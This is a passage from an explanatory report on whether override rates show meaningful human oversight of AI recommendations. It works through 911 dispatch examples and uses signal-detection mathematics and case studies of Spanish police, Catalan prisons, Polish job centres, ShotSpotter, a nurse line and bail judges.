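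Several American rules do contain such a test, but most don't apply to a county's 911 centre. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, requires human oversight when federal agencies use high-impact AI, which includes AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services, but it doesn't bind counties. Under California's privacy regulations, human involvement means knowing how to interpret the output, analysing it along with other relevant information and having the authority to change the decision. That definition is close to the ICO's, but the regulations apply to businesses. Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review", as Green notes, but the law covers only that technology.

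Medical-device law comes closer to dispatch, although it regulates the software and not the centre. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. In 2022 guidance, which it has since revised, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that people are more prone to automation bias when they must act urgently. A call-taker who receives an alert during a cardiac-arrest call must do so. It is also doubtful whether a 911 call-taker without clinical training counts as a health professional, so the maker of software that issues these alerts could find it hard to use the exemption.

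Most of what American centres follow is professional guidance, which becomes binding only if a state, a contract or the centre's own policy adopts it. APCO and NENA, the two main professional associations for 911, publish voluntary standards, including one on quality assurance that recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the Medical Priority Dispatch System, accredits centres partly on how closely their call-takers follow its protocol. This rewards compliance, so a call-taker who departed from the script because something sounded wrong might lower her centre's score.

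Intrado's requirement of human authorisation is the company's own commitment. Such a promise can still have legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But to show that a vendor's claim of human control was false, the commission would need evidence of how dispatchers used the product on real calls.

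## What can an override rate show, and what can it not?

An override rate can prove that dispatchers miss most of the software's errors, but no realistic rate can prove that they catch them, because dispatchers can override good recommendations as well as bad ones. To measure how many errors they catch, a centre also has to know which recommendations were wrong, which is often hard to establish in dispatch.

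*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for human oversight under the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Calculating an override rate costs little more than completing a checklist.

### Two centres with the same rate

Every override rejects either a wrong recommendation or a correct one. A share *e* of the recommendations are wrong, and dispatchers override a share *h* of those (the catch rate). The remaining share, 1 − *e*, are correct, and dispatchers override a share *f* of those (the false override rate). Adding the two kinds of override together gives

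$$o = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

The override rate, *o*, is the errors caught plus the correct recommendations rejected, each as a share of all recommendations. A centre that knows only *o* has one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose the software at each of two centres makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 50 are wrong. Dispatchers at Centre A catch 80% of the errors and reject 1% of the correct recommendations. Dispatchers at Centre B pay no attention to the calls and override 5% of the recommendations at random.

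| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Total overrides | 49.5 | 50 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 5% |

The override rates are practically the same, but Centre A's dispatchers catch 16 times as many errors. If each decision has only two options, such as high or low priority, rejecting a correct recommendation always produces a wrong decision. Centre B's dispatchers then make the results worse. Averaged over many months, Centre B ends each month with 95 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if its dispatchers had accepted every recommendation. Centre A ends each month with 19.5.

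Setting a minimum override rate doesn't solve this. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected. That rule would flag Centre A but not Centre B. ThinkTech warns that a low rate can also mean the AI is very accurate, and recommends comparing it with a baseline from the first months of use, when reviewers were more vigilant. But an update that removes half the software's errors will also push the rate below that baseline, even if the dispatchers remain just as vigilant.

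### What a low rate proves

Dispatchers can't catch more errors than they make overrides. In the equation, the term for false overrides can't be negative, so *eh* can't exceed *o*, and therefore

$$h \le \frac{o}{e}.$$

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and dispatchers override 0.5%, they catch at most 10% of the errors. For every 1,000 recommendations, the software makes 50 errors and dispatchers override five times, so at least 45 errors get through. The catch rate could be lower, even zero if all five overrides rejected correct recommendations.

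The weak point is *e*, which a record of recommendations and overrides doesn't contain. With an override rate of 0.5%, the bound changes as follows:

| Machine error rate | Largest share of errors that dispatchers could have caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% or less | 100% |

An operator can therefore explain any low override rate by claiming that the software is rarely wrong, and the override rate can't show whether that is true. An accuracy figure from a vendor's tests in another city is a poor substitute for *e*, because the callers and the mix of emergencies differ. A centre can't work out *e* from its own overrides either. If it counts a recommendation as wrong whenever a dispatcher rejects it and as correct whenever she accepts it, the catch rate is always 100%.

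A fairly small review can make the bound useful. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen recommendations, without knowing what the dispatchers did, and find that 10 were wrong. The best estimate of *e* is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. Even at the bottom of that range, dispatchers with an override rate of 0.5% caught at most about 21% of the errors.

### What a high rate proves

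An override rate higher than the error rate proves that dispatchers rejected some correct recommendations, but it usually can't prove that they caught any errors. If dispatchers override 20% of recommendations and 5% are wrong, they reject at least 15 correct recommendations out of every 100 made. All 20 overrides could be of correct recommendations, in which case the dispatchers missed every error. The rate would have to exceed 95%, the share of recommendations that are correct, to prove that they caught at least one error.

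Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range of final accuracy possible at any given override rate when there are two options. If the software is right 95% of the time and people override 5% of its recommendations, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. Perfect accuracy is possible only when the override rate equals the software's error rate. The two rates are equal at Centre B, but its decisions are 90.5% accurate.

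Their results also imply that people who override the software more than twice as often as it errs must make the final decisions less accurate than the software's own, because they overrule more correct outputs than incorrect ones. If the software errs 5% of the time, this happens at any override rate above 10%.

A dispatch centre above that line shouldn't necessarily tell its staff to stop overriding, because accuracy counts all errors equally. A dispatcher who raises 20 low priorities to catch one stroke lowers her accuracy but may save a life. Choosing a vehicle also involves more than two options, so catching an error doesn't guarantee a good decision. She may be right to reject ambulance 12 but still pick a worse replacement than the ambulance across the road. The equation for *o* and the bound on *h* hold for any number of options, but the accuracy figures hold only for two.

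### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to override

Signal detection theory separates a dispatcher's ability to recognise errors from her readiness to act on her doubts. Researchers developed it in the 1950s for problems such as a radar operator deciding whether a faint blip is an aircraft. An operator who reports every blip never misses an aircraft, so to judge his skill one must also count his false alarms. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using the theory to study how people detect an AI system's errors.

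Applied to overrides, the theory assumes that each recommendation looks more or less wrong to the dispatcher. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd. She overrides a recommendation if it looks bad enough to pass her personal threshold. If the impressions from correct and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of equal width, then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,].$$

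Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. The first quantity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. It is zero if she can't tell them apart. The second, *c*, is the position of her threshold. It is positive if she is reluctant to override and negative if she overrides readily.

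| | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | 80% | 1% | 4.95% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Centre A, more reluctant | 44% | 0.04% | 2.2% | 3.17 | 1.74 |
| Centre B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |
| Centre B, with a quota | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 |

The second row shows what might happen if Centre A required a written justification for every override. Its dispatchers still recognise errors as well as before, but they act only on the most obvious ones, and the catch rate falls by almost half. In the last row, Centre B's managers have ordered staff to override 20% of recommendations. The dispatchers catch 10 errors instead of 2.5, but they also reject 190 correct recommendations instead of 47.5. Centre A could fix its problem by dropping the requirement, while Centre B's dispatchers need better information or training.

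There is also no single override rate that is ideal everywhere. If a missed error and a false override do equal harm, and 5% of recommendations are wrong, a dispatcher should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a correct one. For dispatchers with Centre A's skill, the best override rate is then about 4.3%. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the best rate is about 8.1%. Two equally good centres could therefore have very different rates because one has ambulances to spare, which makes a false override less harmful there.

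A high catch rate can be misleading too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice, which matches Centre A. But they also rejected 66% of the correct advice. Those averages give a *d′* of only about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so a positive *c* in their paper means reluctance to accept advice.)

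They also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's advice, settled each disagreement. This person went against the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and agreed with it in 71% of the cases where it was right. The procedure caught fewer of the AI's errors than simply giving people the advice did, but its decisions were about 4.5 percentage points more accurate because the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

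Similar accuracy can also hide differences in how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with various kinds of simulated AI help. Accuracy was similar across the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared the theme present. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the sets apart, but their evidence thresholds were no different. The study measured the threshold for declaring a theme present, not for overruling the AI. If a similar shift occurred in dispatch, dispatchers could send more ambulances with sirens unnecessarily and miss fewer strokes, or the reverse, with no change in overall accuracy.

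None of this can be calculated from the override rate alone, because both formulas need the catch rate and the false override rate.

### Whether the dispatcher was right to begin with

A low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that dispatchers defer to the software. One dispatcher may suspect a stroke but drop the idea when the software proposes a low priority. Another may have thought from the start that the patient had simply fallen. Both miss the error, but only the first deferred to the software.

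Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish these cases by asking people for a decision before they see the advice and another one afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she stuck to the right answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.

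They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases can't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Suppose a dispatcher receives 50 wrong recommendations. On her own, she would have judged 20 of those calls correctly, and she keeps to her view in 16 of the 20, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. If she misses the other 30, her catch rate is 32%. A manager who saw only the catch rate might send her on a course about automation bias when she needs practice in recognising strokes.

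Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was wrong about half of the 16 reviews. People who saw its answer without an explanation kept their own correct answers 72% of the time, but switched to the AI's correct answers only 30% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised the rate of correct switches to 39% and made no significant difference to how often people kept their own correct answers. An override rate would probably have shown only that people disagreed with the AI a little less often.

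However, many jobs don't include a separate first decision, which is partly why Schoeffer and colleagues chose to study advice that arrives together with the task. A dispatch centre that records only the recommendation and the final decision can't calculate either of Schemmer's measures.

Researchers often report the "agreement fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of decisions that match the system's. This is one minus the override rate. Eight of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported it, but the review concludes that it doesn't capture whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

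Researchers haven't agreed on a measure to replace the override rate. If a dispatcher and the software both wrongly classify a stroke as a minor fall, the traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues don't. An operator that reports an over-reliance rate therefore has to state which definition it used.

### When is a recommendation wrong?

The catch rate, the false override rate and the error rate all depend on someone deciding which recommendations were wrong. Reviewers could compare each priority with the hospital's diagnosis, what the crew found on arrival, or what an experienced dispatcher thinks after listening to the recording. These standards will often give different answers.

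The diagnosis comes hours or days later and includes information that nobody had during the call. Suppose a caller reports that her father has tripped and mentions no other symptoms, and a scan the next morning shows a stroke. The low priority was wrong for the patient, but the dispatcher may have had no way to know. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that how well people detect errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are. A fair judgement of the dispatcher would count only errors she could have found with the available information and a reasonable question or two. But if the operator claims that human review keeps patients safe, the undetectable errors have to count too, because human review doesn't stop them.

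Later information is also missing for some patients, and probably not at random. A crew may leave a low-priority patient at home. If he goes to a different hospital two days later, the dispatch centre may never learn that he was seriously ill, and it would then underestimate how often its low-priority ratings were wrong.

The response can change the outcome. Suppose the software gives a low priority to a woman with a rash, but the dispatcher hears her wheezing and sends an ambulance at once. The crew treats a severe allergic reaction within minutes, and the woman arrives at the hospital looking well. A reviewer who sees only the hospital record may conclude that the software was right and count a good override as a false one. The patient's condition when the crew arrived is a better standard than her condition at discharge. Overrides about which ambulance to send are hard to judge because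 nobody observes how long the other ambulance would have taken.

Some recommendations are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If only one ambulance is free, and one caller has chest pain and another is short of breath, five experienced dispatchers might split three to two over who should get it. Treating the majority view as correct would count a reasonable disagreement as an error by the software or the dispatcher. A centre could also raise its override rate by sending the ambulance to the other patient in cases like this, without making anyone safer.

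*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) offers a way to handle such cases by letting an event count as a signal to some degree. An override could then be partly a catch and partly a false override. With the three-to-two split, a recommendation might count as 40% wrong. This avoids false precision about individual calls, but someone still has to choose the scale.

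Langer and colleagues point out that people can detect unfair output only relative to some standard of fairness, so someone must also choose that standard. If software sends ambulances wherever they will arrive fastest, rural patients will wait longer, and whether that is an error depends on what the service owes them.

Even a low rate of reviewer error can badly distort the catch rate, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the reviewers at Centre A identify all 50 errors but also mislabel 2% of the correct recommendations as wrong. That adds 19 supposed errors, nearly all of which the dispatchers had rightly accepted. The measured catch rate falls from 80% to 58%, although the dispatchers' decisions are the same.

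### What an average hides

A centre's override rate of 5% could come from one dispatcher who overrides 10% of recommendations and another who overrides none. If the second dispatcher works nights, patients who call at night may get no human review.

Comparing individual dispatchers takes a lot of data, however. A dispatcher who overrides 5% of recommendations in the long run and handles 200 a month will make from about 4 to 16 overrides in a month by chance. Differences between dispatchers can also reflect the calls they get. Suppose everyone overrides 2% of recommendations for simple events and 20% for complex ones. If complex events rise from a tenth of all events to a fifth, the override rate goes from 3.8% to 5.6% without anyone changing how they work.

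Splitting the figures by type of recommendation can reveal failures that the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose a centre has 50 errors and 50 overrides in 1,000 recommendations. By the bound, dispatchers could have caught every error. But suppose 400 of the recommendations were for a low priority, and 30 of those were wrong. Dispatchers overrode only three of the 400, and the other 47 overrides were of recommendations for a higher priority. They therefore caught at most 10% of the errors among the low-priority recommendations, and at least 27 patients who needed a faster response didn't get one.

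Even a true catch rate can hide the errors that matter most. In every 10,000 calls, the cardiac-arrest program misses about 11 arrests and raises about 288 false alerts. If giving no alert counts as a recommendation to treat the call as something else, that makes about 299 errors. Dispatchers who dismiss every false alert but never question the absence of an alert catch 288 of the 299, or 96%, and none of the 11 missed arrests.

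Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but neither an override rate nor a catch rate measures severity.

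## What override rates have been recorded, and what did they mean?

Recorded override rates range from just under 1% in Polish job centres to 44% on an American nurse line, but the rates alone are weak evidence of how well people oversaw the systems. The charge of rubber-stamping is strongest against the Polish clerks and American immigration officers, because there is other evidence of how they made decisions. It is unclear whether the rates of about 5% in Spain reflect rubber-stamping. American bail judges often overrule their algorithm, but when they do, most of them make worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

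No emergency dispatch centre seems to have published its override rate. The nearest comparisons come from other jobs in which a person approves or changes a computer's assessment.

| System | What the person reviews | Override rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Which category of help an unemployed person gets | Just under 1% | Early statistics on the scheme |
| VioGén, Spanish police | A woman's risk of further violence | About 5% | The Interior Ministry |
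| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | An inmate's risk of reoffending | 5% or less | A justice department official |
| ShotSpotter, American cities | Whether a loud noise was gunfire | About 10% | The company |
| Nurse line, American Midwest | How urgently a caller needs care | 44% of referred calls | The doctors who studied it |

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police fill in a questionnaire about the attack, the man and her circumstances. The VioGén system turns the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection, from occasional phone calls to a permanent guard. Officers record whether they agree with the level, and they do about 95% of the time, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a 2018 book from the Interior Ministry.

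The book took that number from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The algorithm auditors Eticas used the same source in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Officials gave The New York Times much the same figure for *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which could reflect a new count or the old one.

Eticas concluded that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to the system. At one point, Eticas also reports the 95% figure as a share of officers rather than of scores, but an average across scores can't show how many officers never change one.

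The ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million risk assessments. That is a reasonable objection to the audit's findings about women's experiences, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure, which came from the ministry's own book and officials.

Whether 5% is too low depends on how often the scores are wrong. According to The New York Times, about 14% of women whom the algorithm rated low-risk reported being harmed again, as did 8% of those it rated negligible-risk. If each low-risk rating in that 14% counts as an error, and if officers changed 5% of low-risk ratings, as they did of ratings overall, they could have corrected at most 36% of those errors (5 divided by 14).

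But a later attack doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. If a low rating means a risk of about one in seven, about one in seven women rated low will be attacked again even if the system works as intended. The ministry could still be wrong to call that risk low, but an officer can't fix the definition by overriding individual scores.

A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed found that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. An override might have mattered most in these cases. But the review covered only women who were killed, so it gives no error rate for the scores. It also doesn't show in how many of the 55 cases the officer had information that should have led them to raise the risk level.

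Officers can also change a score without overriding it. Under the current rules, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), officers may complete the first questionnaire as often as necessary before sending the case to the court, within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This is meant to let them add information, but an officer who thinks the result is too low could also change a doubtful answer, and the final record would show that he agreed with the system. A call-taker can influence dispatch software in the same way when she decides whether to enter a call as a fall or a possible stroke.

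Under the same rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025, officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, so they cannot override a rating of extreme, the highest level. This is a sensible precaution, since a level that is too low can lead to a death. But it also limits the override rate, and it means the ministry's claim that the officer takes the final decision is true only when the officer wants to raise the level.

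The charge of rubber-stamping is unproven, because the 95% could mean either that the police approve scores without thought or that they put their judgement into the questionnaire and then agree with the result.

### Catalan prisons and a tool that is often wrong

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Psychologists, social workers and others interview the inmate and enter the risk factors, and about 100 "validators" review the resulting risk level. An official, Jordi Camps, said the validators agree with that level "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. His figure was an estimate given in an interview, so it is weaker evidence than a published count.

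More is known about RisCanvi's errors than about VioGén's. According to an official 2014 report, the tool had rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

Those three figures are consistent only if about 11% of inmates reoffended. Of every 1,000 inmates, about 110 reoffended, and the tool missed 25 of them. It also rated about 380 of the other 890 as medium or high risk, for a total of roughly 405 wrong predictions. Validators who change at most 5% of results can correct no more than 50 of these errors, or about 12%.

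This is less damning than it looks, because "wrong" here means wrong in hindsight. A validator may rightly agree that an inmate with a history of violence and no job to go to is a medium risk, even if the inmate then stays out of trouble. Supervision may also have helped him do so. The prison service has also adjusted the tool since 2014, partly to reduce false alarms, so the error figures and Camps's estimate may apply to different versions.

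The validators' "final decision" also covers only the risk level. AlgorithmWatch describes them as deciding whether it matches the information that colleagues entered. Parole is a separate decision, and Camps stressed that a low-risk inmate may stay in prison and a high-risk one may leave. A high rate of agreement with the score therefore doesn't measure how often the score determines who gets out.

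Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues that both VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of automation bias. He may be right, but neither these agreement rates nor audits of the tool alone can establish it. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia examined RisCanvi data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases", but professionals could still accept an unbiased score without checking it.

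### A nurse line where doctors changed 44% of the advice

The highest rate in the table comes from a telephone line for patients of a large health system in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Nurses advise callers whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home, following software that recommends how urgently each caller needs care. From October 2020, the nurses could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,196 of these consultations, up to July 2024, in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration*.

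| Physician's decision | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 8,515 | 56.0% |
| Lowered the urgency | 5,164 | 34.0% |
| Raised the urgency | 1,517 | 10.0% |

The physicians' 44% override rate shows that they did not approve everything, but it covers only calls that nurses chose to refer to them for another opinion. The service encouraged nurses to refer calls when the software recommended immediate care.

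The line now handles more than 400,000 calls a year. At that volume, the physicians' 6,681 changes would be less than 0.5% of all calls over the period. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the line covered fewer patients before 2023. An operator could quote either percentage as the rate at which doctors overrule the software. The study has no data on calls that nurses didn't refer, so it can't show whether the nurses were checking the software's advice on those.

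The direction of the changes matters because wrongly lowering the urgency may keep a patient with a heart attack at home, while wrongly raising it sends someone with indigestion to an emergency department for an evening. Physicians lowered the software's recommendations more than three times as often as they raised them, as one would expect with software that is cautious by design and sends some people to hospital who could safely see their own doctor.

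The 1,517 increases are more surprising, because the program was designed to be cautious and in those cases was apparently not cautious enough. But some of them may have had nothing to do with the patient's condition. If the software recommended that a patient be seen within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to send her to the emergency department or let her wait longer. Either choice counts as an override, even if the software's urgency rating was correct.

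The patients' outcomes offer some reassurance about the physicians' decisions to lower urgency. Within 72 hours, 32.1% of the patients whose urgency they had lowered went to one of the health system's emergency departments anyway, compared with 72.7% of those whose urgency they had raised. Judging by the counts that Fogelson and colleagues give, about 2.5% of the patients whose urgency was lowered were admitted, kept for observation or transferred to another facility, compared with about 7% of those whose urgency was raised and about 7% of those for whom the physicians agreed with the software.

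So the physicians seem to have picked out patients who were less ill. But patients who are told they can wait are also less likely to turn up, and the records don't cover hospitals outside the system. The researchers did not look at deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, which are needed to judge whether the reductions were safe.

A hospital doctor can override a drug-safety alert only by prescribing the drug anyway. A high override rate might mean that doctors are reckless, or that the software keeps warning about allergies patients don't have. Someone has to review the individual prescriptions to find out which.

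Some nurse lines don't allow overrides. *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021) lists two products used in Britain, Access and Centramax, as giving nurses no flexibility over the decision. An override rate of zero on such a line would not measure the nurses' vigilance, because they could not override the software.

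The right override rate also depends on the software. In one study in that review, nurses at four British call centres, each with different software, worked through the same 119 low-urgency scenarios. The share of cases they sent to emergency departments ranged from 22% to 44%. At least some of those nurses must have been giving the wrong advice fairly often, so an override rate that is appropriate for one product could be far too low for another.

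High agreement is much stronger evidence that patients got the right care when it is with an independent standard than when it is with the software. In a Belgian study that Islam and colleagues describe, nurses using a program called SALOMON three to six months after their training chose the same urgency as a panel of medical experts in 98.5% of cases.

### Gunshot alerts that people check before dispatch

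ShotSpotter's human reviewers work one step before the police dispatcher. The company's microphones pick up loud bangs, and an algorithm classifies each as gunfire or something else. A reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to send an alert. ShotSpotter stresses that only trained people send the alerts that bring a police response.

The company said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time, according to AP's *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. It presented the disagreements as the reason for employing reviewers. NCJA, an American criminal-justice association, says in its summary of the story that the company aims to classify each sound in under a minute and sends its alerts to 911 dispatchers as well as the police.

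The company's figure combines two kinds of disagreement. A reviewer who changes "gunfire" to "firework" saves the police an unnecessary trip and may spare a passer-by a tense encounter with officers expecting a gunman, while one who changes "firework" to "gunfire" sends officers out. If most of the disagreements are of the second kind, human review increases the number of armed responses.

The reviewers' guidance allows a recording that sounds compelling for gunfire to "override all other characteristics", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, a copy of the AP story. Experts told AP that such guidance, combined with time pressure, could encourage reviewers to call a doubtful sound a gunshot. Nobody has published a count that would test this prediction.

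The company issued 291,726 gunfire alerts in 2021. That count excludes every sound that reviewers rejected, so multiplying it by 10% doesn't give the number of overrides.

Customers may influence the classifications too. The ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System* describes a 2016 trial in which a company expert admitted that staff had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet at a police department's request. He said such changes happened "all the time". If the company records these changes as human overrides, they would make independent review seem more common than it was, because the reviewers had deferred to the customer.

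A 10% rate is therefore not evidence for or against rubber-stamping. A 911 dispatcher who receives an alert may also see less reason to question it because she knows a person has already approved it.

### Judges who override often, and mostly badly

The best evidence on the quality of overrides comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges often overrule it, both to release defendants it would detain and to detain defendants it would release.

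To find out whether the judges were right, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases reached the judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use what happened after lenient judges released people to make estimates for the defendants whom stricter judges detained. They then compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. Keeping the share the same meant that a judge didn't look more accurate just because she detained more people.

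The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase, compared with following the algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator would have learned almost nothing about which judges to trust by ranking them by override rate. The judges are a real example of the pattern in Centre A and Centre B, the two invented dispatch centres with almost equal override rates and very different catch rates.

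The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A dispatcher who upgrades every headache call for a week after a missed stroke would be making a similar mistake.

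Override rates can also change while the quality of decisions stays much the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra agreement apparently came from caution about voters.

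Frequent overrides also don't prove that a judge decides independently of the algorithm, because a judge can reject its advice in many cases and still rely on it in doubtful ones. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations change the risk to the judge of making a decision, presumably because a judge who releases someone against advice is easier to blame if the release goes wrong.

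In other professions, frequent disagreement with recommendations can come from misplaced confidence or from expertise. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

### Where the charge of rubber-stamping holds

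In 2014, Poland introduced software that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help they could apply for, and people in the third group, with the most serious difficulties, got little help in practice. Clerks could override the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100.

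There is evidence that the software was not accurate enough to justify that rate. The national audit office found the system ineffective and said that it could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, so confidence in its accuracy probably doesn't explain why staff accepted 99% of its results.

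Clerks reportedly accepted the results because they mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Those are reasons to approve a result whether or not it is right. This evidence makes the Polish case stronger than the Spanish ones, and it would still count if the rate had been 5%.

In many offices clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, but in others they used the score as one part of a broader assessment. Some may also have steered the result through the answers they entered. They had to choose one of 22 set options to match what a person said was the main obstacle to finding work, which left room for judgement that an override rate wouldn't measure. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

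In American immigration detention decisions, officers used a risk assessment tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. If the officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should then have overridden far more of its recommendations, since it now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. Supervisors offset that increase by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release.

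This is hard to reconcile with independent judgement, although the officers may have read the change as an order. If the agency that runs the tool removes release as an option, its staff can reasonably conclude that it wants people detained. The officers would then have been obeying the agency rather than showing automation bias, but in either case their approval added little to the tool's recommendation.

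## What would the dispatcher have decided without the recommendation?

Dispatchers would often have decided differently, judging by a Swedish trial in which they had to choose between waiting patients. They sent the ambulance to the patient the software recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see its advice, and 54.0% of the time when they couldn't. Seeing the advice therefore seems to have changed more than half of the decisions on which they would otherwise have disagreed with the software. An override rate can't measure this effect because it counts only the disagreements that remain after the dispatcher has seen the advice.

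### Why agreement proves so little

If a dispatcher accepts 95 of 100 recommended priorities, the log will show five overrides whether or not the software influenced her. She may have judged every call herself and reached the same answer 95 times, in which case the software changed nothing. Or she may have been inclined to disagree on 30 calls and dropped 25 of those objections after seeing the recommendation.

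Asking the dispatcher wouldn't settle the question. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational AI advice, notes that people's opinion of an AI adviser doesn't always match how much they rely on it. The study therefore measured separately whether people recognised the AI's influence and whether their decisions changed.

To find out what a dispatcher would have done alone, a centre has to see her decide without the advice. It can't run the same call twice, but it can compare similar groups of calls. A hidden-recommendation comparison works like this:

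1. The software computes a recommendation for every eligible case and stores it.
2. A random number determines whether the dispatcher sees it.
3. The dispatcher decides, and the system records her choice.
4. An analyst counts how often her choice matched the stored recommendation, separately for the hidden and the shown cases.

Because the two groups are assigned at random, they should contain similar patients. Agreement in the group where the recommendation is hidden estimates how often dispatchers reach the software's answer by themselves, and any extra agreement in the group where it is shown comes from the display. The Copenhagen trial suppressed cardiac-arrest alerts in the same way.

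### Who gets the next ambulance in Uppsala

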